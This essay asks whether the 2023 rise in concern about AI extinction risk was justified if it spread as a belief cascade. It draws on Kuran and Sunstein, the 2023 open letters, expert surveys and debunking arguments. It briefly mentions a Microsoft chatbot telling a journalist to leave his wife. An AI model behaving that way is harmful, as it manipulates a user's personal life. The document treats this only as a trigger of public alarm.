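# Judging whether the 2023 surge in AI risk concern was justified, if it spread as a cascade

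## What a belief cascade is, and how AI extinction concern spread in 2023

In 2023, the view that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause human extinction spread within a few months from a fairly small circle of researchers and writers to front pages and government statements. Social scientists call it a cascade when people take up a belief, or start to voice it, because others already have. Several critics described the 2023 shift in roughly those terms. If they were right, whether this counts against the fear depends a good deal on what kind of cascade it was and what set it off.

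### Three kinds of cascade

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In their 1999 paper, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, they tried to explain why the American public and its regulators sometimes panic over small hazards. An example set in an apartment building shows the mechanisms they had in mind.

In an informational cascade, people act on what others did, and their own information no longer affects their choice. For example, one tenant in a building thinks the tap water tastes odd and starts buying bottled water. A second tenant notices the same taste and does likewise. The third tenant's water tastes fine to her, but she has seen both neighbours carrying bottles and reasons that they probably noticed something she missed, so she buys bottles too. Later tenants see even more neighbours with bottles and do the same,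 however their own water tastes. Each tenant's own taste of the water is a private signal, which is evidence that one person has independently of what others say or do. From the third tenant onward, people's choices no longer reveal their private signals, so a newcomer who sees forty tenants with bottles learns no more about the water than one who saw only the first two.

Kuran and Sunstein define the term more loosely, as any process in which people with incomplete information base their beliefs on the apparent beliefs of others. People with a lot of private information may hold out (a water chemist on the fifth floor would test her own tap). Cascades can also be local, staying within one region, demographic group or core of activists. An AI researcher who relies partly on respected colleagues and partly on her own experiments could belong to a cascade in this loose sense but not in the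 strict one.

In a reputational cascade, people voice a view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think. A father in the building who is sure the tap water is fine still brings bottled water to a children's party, because he doesn't want to be judged for serving tap water. The other parents see one more person avoiding the tap water, even though he still thinks it's fine.

Kuran and Sunstein call the two combined an availability cascade. It is fed by the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples of it are easy to recall. Once the whole building is talking about water, every upset stomach brings the water to mind, and each retelling makes the next one easier to believe. Kuran and Sunstein add that a striking event generally triggers the process, and that "availability entrepreneurs" (activists, officials, companies or journalists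 who understand how it works) try to start cascades that suit their agendas, for selfish or altruistic reasons.

The water may still be unsafe, since the first two tenants may have tasted the effects of a leaking pipe. Kuran and Sunstein accept this point. They see "nothing irrational about participating in an informational cascade", since people who know little about a risk do well to learn from others, and they think such campaigns often do good by "overcoming public torpor". But their three detailed cases are all scares they judge mistaken, so the article is better evidence that cascades can go wrong than of how often they do.

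### From ChatGPT to the autumn of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By January, according to Murray, writing for the University of California, more than 100 million people were using it, and in February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. If the shift was an availability cascade, these striking events are good candidates for its trigger, because they gave people who had never read an argument about AI risk a vivid experience to connect with such arguments. They were also evidence of a sort, since they showed what the technology could do. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March.

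*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated eight days later. In this open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, the signers asked all AI labs to stop training any model stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. The letter asks whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilization. The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. Someone who worried only about propaganda could have signed it, so the signature count, which eventually reached 31,810, is weak evidence of how many people feared extinction.

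One early signer was Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for work on neural networks. He signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with him, left Google at the start of May to speak more freely. "I'm sounding the alarm," he told a conference that week, as MIT Sloan reported. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, according to Fortune (2023). Both men gave their own reasons, and how much their agreement counts as evidence depends on how independent those reasons were.

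On 30 May another nonprofit, the San Francisco-based Center for AI Safety, published the sentence that most people now associate with the episode. Its *Statement on AI Risk* reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The statement has 22 words and contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it in good conscience.

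More than 350 people had signed when the statement came out, including Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, had not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before it reached the major labs, where some employees signed. A cascade requires people to decide in sequence, and those who saw the text later may have known who had already signed. But the sequence doesn't prove a cascade, since a researcher who already firmly agreed with the statement for her own reasons would also have signed once the text reached her.

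The organisers were open about wanting to change what people believed about each other. The preamble to the statement gives one of its aims as to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who take the gravest risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, because they had voiced such worries only in private. If Hendrycks was right, social pressure had kept worried people quiet before May 2023, and part of the surge was people admitting to a belief they already held. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account can be checked against what researchers said in anonymous surveys before 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and presented the statement as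 affirming a growing public sentiment. This was an appeal to what other people think, and cascades depend on that kind of information.

Governments responded quickly. The Center for AI Safety's June newsletter reported that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had shared the statement and written that his government was "looking very carefully at this". It also noted that the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction a few months earlier, whereas a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk from advanced AI. The plan came out a week before the statement, so it could not have been a response to it. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries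 and the European Union endorsed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm.

The attention did not last. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes policymakers moving away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, and in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) treated the subject as one the public had dropped. Then in September 2026 a warning posted by Jacob Coxon drew more than 100 million views within days. Fortune (2026) compared it with a nearly identical 2024 resignation post by the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, which drew 6.1 million. An audience can evidently grow sixteenfold while the argument stays much the same, so the amount of attention a risk receives is a poor measure of the risk itself.

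### Who called it a contagion, a panic or a cult

The most quoted label comes from Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. "Ghost stories are contagious," she told Will Douglas Heaven for a June 2023 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "it's really exciting and stimulating to be afraid." The article, which Low (2023) reposted in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*, includes the subheading "The doom contagion". In the same interview, Whittaker also claimed that there was no more evidence for existential risk in 2023 than in 1950. Her case rests mostly on that claim, because a contagious story can be true, and calling it a ghost story assumes that it isn't.

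Heaven's other interviews show how hard it is to separate social influence from evidence. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, told him that existential risk "has always been a good story", which would explain the concern as contagion. But Chollet also said that people had seen a sudden jump in capabilities and took it as a sign of further jumps. Anyone could draw that inference, sound or not, without being influenced by others. In 2015, Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI lab, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By June 2023 he was keeping "an open mind", and he mentioned both the pace of progress and that other scientists were rethinking the risks, though he still struggled to see how AI could lead to extinction. Even Ng might find it difficult to say how much of that partial shift came from the technology and how much from his colleagues.

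A week after the extinction statement, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. Guzman (2023) reported on the essay in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*. Andreessen called the reaction to AI a "moral panic", which he defined as "a social contagion", and described the community concerned with AI risk as a cult. He conceded that a moral panic can form around a legitimate concern, but held that panics are irrational by nature. Kuran and Sunstein judge people who join a cascade less harshly. Later that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he complained that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels.

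In *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea and paper the most important he had come across in twenty years. The essay never mentions AI, though he may well consider AI fear an availability cascade. Even then, the label could give his argument only limited support, because he writes that nobody can judge a topic's importance by the presence, size or absence of a cascade.

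James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comes closest to describing the mechanism. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he calls AI "the latest in a series of panics", all of them wrong, and says that companies and commentators feed a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings" because frightening stories win audiences. These companies and commentators are availability entrepreneurs, though Lewis doesn't use the term. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* looks for such entrepreneurs among funders, and credits three wealthy donors with the spread of hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk from AI. Such donations can pay for publicity for a weak argument or for research that a sound one needs.

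### The view that the alarm was overdue

Others see the rise in concern during those months as a late correction. Hendrycks, in the center's press release, pointed out that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and said it was not too early to build safeguards. On this view, the earlier quiet was strange, because the arguments predated 2023. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were among those who warned about superintelligent systems in 2014, according to Brookings. Heaven summarises a 2017 paper, co-written by the philosopher Karina Vold, which argued that people might build a machine that outsmarts everyone, be unable to control it, and find it doing things they do not want. Kuran and Sunstein also leave room for this reading, since they credit some campaigns with forcing debate on problems that had festered for years while few people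 spoke up.

The dated events fit both stories. For the sake of argument, then, grant the critics their description and assume that the 2023 shift was at least partly a cascade. Judging whether the concern was justified takes these steps:

1. State which belief is up for judgement, who held it, and by what standard to call it justified.
2. Separate how the belief spread from whether it is right.
3. Work out how much evidence a cascade carries, given that its later members may add none.
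4. Look for reasons that the prominent endorsers of 2023 had independently of one another.
5. Compare the episode with earlier alarms, both false and true, whose outcome is now clear.
6. Check the concern against what has happened in AI since 2023.
7. Decide what findings would show that the concern ran above the risk, below it or close to it.

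## Stating which belief is judged, whose it is and by what standard

"Concern about AI extinction surged in 2023" can mean at least four different things:

- Attention: how much people read, write and talk about the risk.
- Public endorsement: how many people put their names to the claim that it is serious.
- Private credence: the probability people would give if nobody could see who had answered.
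- Priority: how much money, effort and regulation people think the risk deserves, compared with other problems.

Even in one person, the estimated probability of a catastrophe, attention to the subject, public statements and policy views can change separately. Suppose a machine learning researcher thought in 2022 that advanced AI had a 5% chance of ending in human extinction, but never mentioned it at work. By June 2023 she is reading about the subject every morning. She signs the Center for AI Safety's statement, partly because Hinton has signed it and the topic no longer feels embarrassing. She also wants governments to fund more safety research, since she now expects powerful systems sooner. Her estimate is still 5%. Evidence that she signed under social pressure would have no bearing on whether that estimate was reasonable.

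Priority also depends on more than credence. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may want a large research programme because the stakes are high, while someone at 20% may oppose one because he thinks it wouldn't help. The extinction statement was a claim about priority, so a signer could be right about it and badly wrong about the probability, or the other way round.

The belief needs a stated probability, because "AI might cause human extinction" is true even if the chance is one in a billion. The belief judged here is that advanced AI has at least a few percent chance of causing an extinction-level outcome, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

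### What AI researchers answered before and after the surge

The best record of private credence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyses the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the first.

In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six venues, including those two. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they tested a $50 payment on a pilot group and offered it to everyone after seeing that it raised the response rate. The invitations promised anonymity.

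The timing of the two rounds is useful because nearly all of the surge falls between them. The 2022 round closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT came out, and the 2023 round ran in October, four months after the extinction statement.

For the main risk question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

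| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML and four others |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can outperform humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
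| Year with a 50% chance that machines can outperform humans in every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Share who want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, these researchers came to expect human-level machines much sooner, but their median probability of catastrophe did not change, and the mean and the share of more worried researchers both fell. The mean probability of extremely good outcomes also fell slightly, so opinion seems to have moved towards the middle rather than towards optimism.

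The fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be sampling noise. The risk question had 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so the standard error on the difference is about 2.3 percentage points, and the drop is more than four times that. The added venues don't seem to explain it either, since the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

Dropouts could explain the fall, though. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, against 95% in 2023. If everyone who left in 2022 before reaching the risk question would have answered below 10%, the true share answering 10% or more that year would have been about 36%, and the fall would disappear. Even under that extreme assumption, there is no large rise. It is therefore safer to conclude that credence did not surge than that it fell.

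In 2019, between the surveys with 5% medians, another team put a similar question to people who had published at the same two conferences and got a median of 2%. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that the team had reworded many of the questions, so the gap may come from the wording. The result is still a reason not to treat 5% as fixed. People also tend to pick round numbers when asked for a small probability, which can keep a median the same while opinions shift.

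The shift in dates also needs some care. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) observes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. The question's wording also matters a great deal. The half of respondents who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Even 34 years is sooner than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the direction of the change looks reliable, although the year 2047 doesn't.

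Earlier dates can justify more concern without any change in the 5%. The main risk question is conditional: it asks how things will go if such machines exist. Take a researcher who in 2022 gave a 40% chance to their existing by 2050, and a 5% chance to catastrophe if they do. For her, the chance that they arrive by 2050 and end in catastrophe was 2%. If GPT-4 moved the 40% to 55% and left the 5% alone, the product is now 2.75%, which is more than a third higher. She has good reason to think about the problem more, and she learned nothing new about whether such machines would be dangerous. (The same sum with the survey's mean credences, 14% and then 9%, gives a slight decline, from 5.6% to 5.0%.)

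The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, before the surge, and by only 2 points in the following year, that of ChatGPT and the open letters. But respondents were comparing priority with its current level, which was probably rising in 2023, so a steady 70% may hide growing support. The survey also defined safety research broadly enough to include work on bias, so respondents could want more of it without fearing extinction.

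Researchers also distinguished importance from urgency. The 2023 team showed some of them Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system may pursue a badly specified goal and give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these researchers, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

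If fear had spread through the private beliefs of ordinary AI researchers, their anonymous answers in October 2023 should have been gloomier than those from summer 2022, but they weren't. The steady median also fits Hendrycks's account, in which some researchers were worried long before they admitted it. There could still have been a cascade in attention or endorsement, or one among journalists, officials or voters, whom AI Impacts didn't survey. In 2023, 55% of the respondents who were asked thought that concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022.

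The unchanged 5% estimate doesn't vindicate anyone, because researchers might have been wrong by the same amount in all three rounds or failed to react to evidence that should have changed their estimate.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the title of its results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that expected dates moved closer once more. The two earlier surveys are more useful for judging 2023, because one came before the events and the other after.

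### Objections to the surveys

Several researchers think the 2023 survey's questions steer people towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built.

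He is right about the main risk question. But each respondent also received one of three direct questions with no such assumption. The broadest was how likely future advances in AI are to cause an extinction-level outcome, and the median answer was also 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

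Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it invites speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. One of the direct questions did name a mechanism of sorts, human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for AI causing such an outcome in any way. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than AI causing the outcome at all. Different random groups answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but as a group the researchers gave incoherent probabilities.

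The means also differ by question. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% on the conditional question, where five outcomes had to share 100%, while the mean on the broad direct question was 16.2%. Grace and colleagues also cite a different study as a caveat to their own results. When researchers in that study showed college graduates the odds of some other rare events before asking about AI extinction, the graduates' estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

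Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million risk would type 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. If the estimates came only from inexperience with small probabilities, we would expect more thought to lower them. Her reply makes it unlikely that most respondents' true credences are tiny, but it doesn't show that 5% is precise, and Grace herself describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

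Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that the survey attracts junior people who get less email and people keen to have their voices heard. She also criticised the team for leaving out AI ethics conferences.

Grace's best answer to concerns about selection bias comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of such machines. They are unlikely to have joined out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and few people quit on reaching the risk questions.

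The evidence on seniority is more mixed than AI Impacts suggests. Researchers with over 1,000 citations took part at only 69% of the base rate, but 59% of those who did gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, about the same as the 58% among all respondents. Among people with twenty or more years in their field, the share was 48%, so that group's median was a little below 5%. Other selection effects may work in the opposite direction. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher risk estimates and responded less often. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also raises the possibility that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

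Some critics also distrust the funding because part of it came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, a movement that gives a lot of weight to AI extinction risk. Grace answers that much of the money went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

Overall, I think these objections do real damage to the level and much less to the trend.

A question that frightens people will bias their answers in both years, so any constant bias cancels out when 2022 is compared with 2023. The series is therefore fairly good evidence that researchers' private credence did not change much, though the 5% is not a reliable measurement of the risk itself.

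### Why only 3% named existential risk

In a University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

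The team published in March 2026 but collected the answers in June and July 2024, so the answers describe opinion about a year after the extinction statement. The team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on the preprint server arXiv, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of surveys started, while Grace's figure of 4% matches the number analysed.

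The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. They coded "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, and some of those answers describe what AI Impacts would count as an extinction-level outcome. Together the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, since one answer could have up to three codes. That would put the combined worry in the same range as misinformation, and no category on the list reaches 11%. More than nine in ten researchers would still have named something else.

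Those researchers can give extinction a 5% chance without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending very badly in the long run, and is nearly certain that it will flood the next election with fake videos, may well name the videos if she has to pick just one worry. The AI Impacts data show the same pattern. In 2023, 86% of the respondents who rated a list of eleven scenarios thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. The scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh.

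O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This is a fair complaint about headlines that reduced thousands of answers to "5 percent". But an open question about researchers' single greatest worry can't replace a probability estimate, because it measures something closer to priority. The UCL result is evidence against the claim that extinction was AI researchers' main worry in 2024. It provides little evidence about whether they thought extinction had a 5% chance, and without an earlier round for comparison, it can't show whether concern surged.

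A preference about the pace of AI is also different from a belief about extinction risk, since a researcher could want a slowdown for unrelated reasons. In 2023, 35% of the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys' questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

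### Whose belief it is

Different groups can give very different answers to the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the broad extinction question from people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023, and their median fell in the range from 40% to 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, answered more than two years after the researchers, and saw slightly different wording. If the evidence supports something like 5%, the typical researcher was about right and the typical audience member was far too worried, so a single verdict on "the concern" would be wrong about one of them.

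At least three groups matter for the 2023 episode: AI researchers, prominent endorsers such as Hinton and Bengio, and the wider public. The researchers' numerical survey answers barely moved. The endorsers are too few to shift a survey median, so it could have stayed the same even if they had changed their minds completely. The public is harder still to judge, because a single poll can't show a change. The 61 percent of Americans whom the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 might have said the same in 2021. To show that public credence surged, a pollster would need to have asked comparable samples the same question before and after the first months of 2023.

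The question would also have to be about extinction. Grace and colleagues compare their results with a July 2023 Harvard CAPS and Harris poll, in which about 80% of registered US voters thought AI misinformation was an important concern. Those voters could be right about misinformation even if AI posed no threat to human survival.

### Justified in 2023, or accurate in 2026

Once the belief and its holder are fixed, the belief can be judged by two standards. It was justified if the evidence its holder had at the time supported it. It was accurate if it was close to the actual risk, meaning the probability supported by the full evidence available at a stated date. For a judgement made now, that date is the end of 2026.

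A belief can be justified without tracking the risk, and vice versa. Imagine an engineer who spent the spring of 2023 testing GPT-4, read the arguments on both sides, and put the risk at 10%. If everything learned by the end of 2026 supports 1%, her estimate was too high, but she may have reasoned as well as anyone could have at the time. Suppose her neighbour got his 10% from a film and never looked into it. If the evidence of 2026 turns out to support 10%, his belief tracked the risk by luck and was still unjustified.

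What counts as justified also depends on who is judging the risk. The engineer could rely on her own tests. A shopkeeper who read that Hinton had left Google to warn people had only testimony, but that can be reason enough to become more worried. If Hinton was mistaken, the shopkeeper's belief is inaccurate, but the shopkeeper wasn't foolish to hold it.

Accuracy is harder to judge because the alarm can change the risk. Suppose people in 2023 correctly put the risk at 10%, and their alarm prompted companies and governments to build better safeguards, which cut it to 4% by 2026. Someone who compared the two figures would conclude that people had overestimated the risk, when their warning had reduced it. The fair comparison is between what people believed in 2023 and what the evidence of 2026 implies about the risk in 2023.

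Humanity's survival so far settles almost nothing on either standard. Someone who gave a 5% chance to extinction from AI within a century, spread evenly over the hundred years, should lower her estimate only to about 4.9% after three uneventful years. A sceptic who gave it 0.1% would also have expected those years to be uneventful. The evidence that can separate the two views is more indirect, such as how fast capabilities have grown and whether developers can control the systems they build. What researchers learned about this after 2023 bears on whether the concern was accurate, but it can't make anyone's belief in 2023 more or less justified.

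## Separating how a belief spread from whether it is right

It is tempting to go straight from the word "cascade" to the conclusion that the 2023 alarm was wrong. Written out, the reasoning is short:

1. Concern about AI extinction spread as a cascade.
2. Cascades spread beliefs regardless of whether they are true.
3. So the concern is mistaken.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If cascades spread true and false beliefs equally well, the fact that a belief spread through one is not evidence for or against it.

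Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy: rejecting or accepting a claim merely because of where it came from. Whether the pipe under the apartment building leaks doesn't depend on how the tenants came to worry about it. Sometimes the origin of a belief is also a good reason to hold it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) explains his belief that Tom's baby is a boy by pointing to a memory, which causes the belief and may also justify it. Similarly, "you're only worried because you spent a month testing GPT-4" is hardly an objection, since the testing may have provided evidence for the worry.

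### What Kuran and Sunstein claim about accuracy

The argument would be stronger if beliefs that spread through cascades were mostly false, but Kuran and Sunstein's article doesn't claim that they are. Its opening sentence describes the effects of these mechanisms on regulation as "sometimes desirable" and at other times harmful. Kuran and Sunstein treat widespread error as conditional, and they allow that other mechanisms may keep people's beliefs in line with the facts. They write that an informational cascade can go wrong only if most people have little reliable information of their own.

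Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" deliberately limits its detailed examples to mistaken alarms, such as the scares over the Love Canal waste dump and the apple pesticide Alar. According to a footnote, they chose these cases to illustrate regulation prompted by cascades "rather than sound evidence".

The article also lists many other social changes that involved availability cascades, including the struggle for black civil rights, the fall of communism and the campaigns against smoking. It puts tobacco deaths at about 400,000 Americans a year, so in that case a cascade spread alarm about a hazard that the article treats as enormous. If it had opened with smoking, the same theory would have left readers with a very different impression.

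### When the origin of a belief undermines it

A better argument against the 2023 concern gives up on showing that it was false and goes after its support. This is a debunking argument, and *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* sets out its general form. Applied to AI, it runs:

1. People came to believe in a serious extinction risk through a process that would have produced this belief whether or not it was true.
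2. Anyone who learns this about one of their beliefs should abandon it.
3. So these people should abandon the belief.

The paper's example is a virus that makes its hosts believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. A person who learns that she has the virus no longer has a reason to believe this. But she hasn't learned that sunlight is safe, and if she also has a good study of skin cancer, she can still rely on that study.

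The textbook chapter *Truth, Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief* distinguishes two ways new information can defeat a belief. Suppose you think a friend is in the library because you saw her walk in ten minutes ago. If she then video-calls you from a beach, you have a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. If you learn instead that her identical twin studies in that library, you have an undercutting defeater, which removes your reason for the belief, though your friend may well be in there. Learning that a belief spread as a cascade gives you at most an undercutting defeater.

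After an undercutting defeater, a person should return to the credence that her other evidence supports. Take a programmer who read Russell's argument about badly specified goals in 2021 and put the risk at 4%. In May 2023 she sees that hundreds of experts have signed the extinction statement, and she goes up to 12%. If she later learns that all of them simply copied one another, she should go back to 4%. Her brother started at 0.1% and also went up to 12% because of the signatures, so he should go back to 0.1%. The discovery is the same, yet she can still believe that the risk is at least a few percent and he can't. (If only some of the signers were copying, both should stop somewhere higher, depending on how much evidence remains.)

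For AI researchers as a group, the 2023 surge matters even less. Their median answer was already 5% in the summer of 2022, so ignoring everything that happened afterwards barely changes it. An earlier cascade among researchers could have produced that 5%, and Kuran and Sunstein think such local cascades are common. But showing that one did would require evidence about how researchers formed their views before 2022, which the headlines of 2023 can't provide.

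In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls a factor an irrelevant influence if it has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The paper starts with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth that those from Harvard tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

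Upbringing and schooling influence almost everything people think, so if every irrelevant influence destroyed a belief's support, hardly any belief would still be supported. But Vavova rejects the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's suggestion that people with good evidence can count themselves lucky to have had the right upbringing. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine ought to doubt it. Vavova thinks that discovering an irrelevant influence is sometimes evidence of error, and that it matters when it is.

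By that standard, a cascade mixes relevant and irrelevant influences. An informed person's judgement is relevant because it usually has some bearing on the truth. Seeing a headline repeatedly makes the risk easier to recall, but the repetition has no bearing on the truth.

It is also only partly true that the alarm of 2023 would have spread whether or not the danger was real. Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, it would probably have stayed much smaller, so the public was responding to real events. But people were mostly responding to how capable AI looked. Even if advanced AI were going to be easy to control, ChatGPT and GPT-4 would still have come out, and most of the headlines that spring would have looked the same. The debunking argument is therefore fairly strong against anyone whose worry came from those headlines, but much weaker against people who had arguments about why capable systems would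 be hard to control.

Plenty of people can't tell how much of their worry came from the arguments and how much from other people's worry. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", where learning about an irrelevant factor gives cause for concern but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that people in these cases have a practical reason to do something about the concern. A newspaper reader who put the risk at 10% in 2023, and can't say why, could start by reading the arguments on both sides.

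### How careful people can form a mistaken crowd

Informational cascades can be rational, although Andreessen held that panics are irrational by nature. *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) analyses a simple game that shows why. One urn holds two white balls and one black, and another holds two black balls and one white. A coin flip decides which urn is put in a room. People go in one at a time, draw a ball, look at it, put it back, and write on a public board which urn they think it is. Each correct guess earns a reward.

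Suppose the first two people both guess the mostly white urn. The third person can work out that each of them drew a white ball, but she draws a black one. Two white balls and one black make the mostly white urn twice as likely as the other, so she guesses white despite her own draw. Everyone after her is in the same position and also guesses white.

This cascade can be wrong. If the urn is the mostly black one, the first two people both draw white with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both draw black with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so even the premise that cascades spread beliefs regardless of truth is false in the standard model.

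The group still does badly for its size. If a hundred people drew balls in secret and pooled what they saw, they would pick the right urn more than 99.9% of the time. When they guess in turn and in public, they settle on the wrong urn about one time in five, even though everyone reasons correctly.

Players can't always escape a cascade by noticing that they are in one. Baltag and colleagues prove this using a formal logic of knowledge and belief, and the result holds even for players who know all about cascades and can reason without limit about one another's reasoning. The tenth player, for example, may realise that everyone from the third onward was ignoring their own ball. She then knows about two white balls and her own black one, so white is still the better guess.

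Given this result, the debunking argument should not change the minds of people who had already discounted the copied guesses. People who mistook a hundred guesses for a hundred independent opinions should become less confident when they learn they are in a cascade, and some readers of the 2023 open letters may well have made that mistake.

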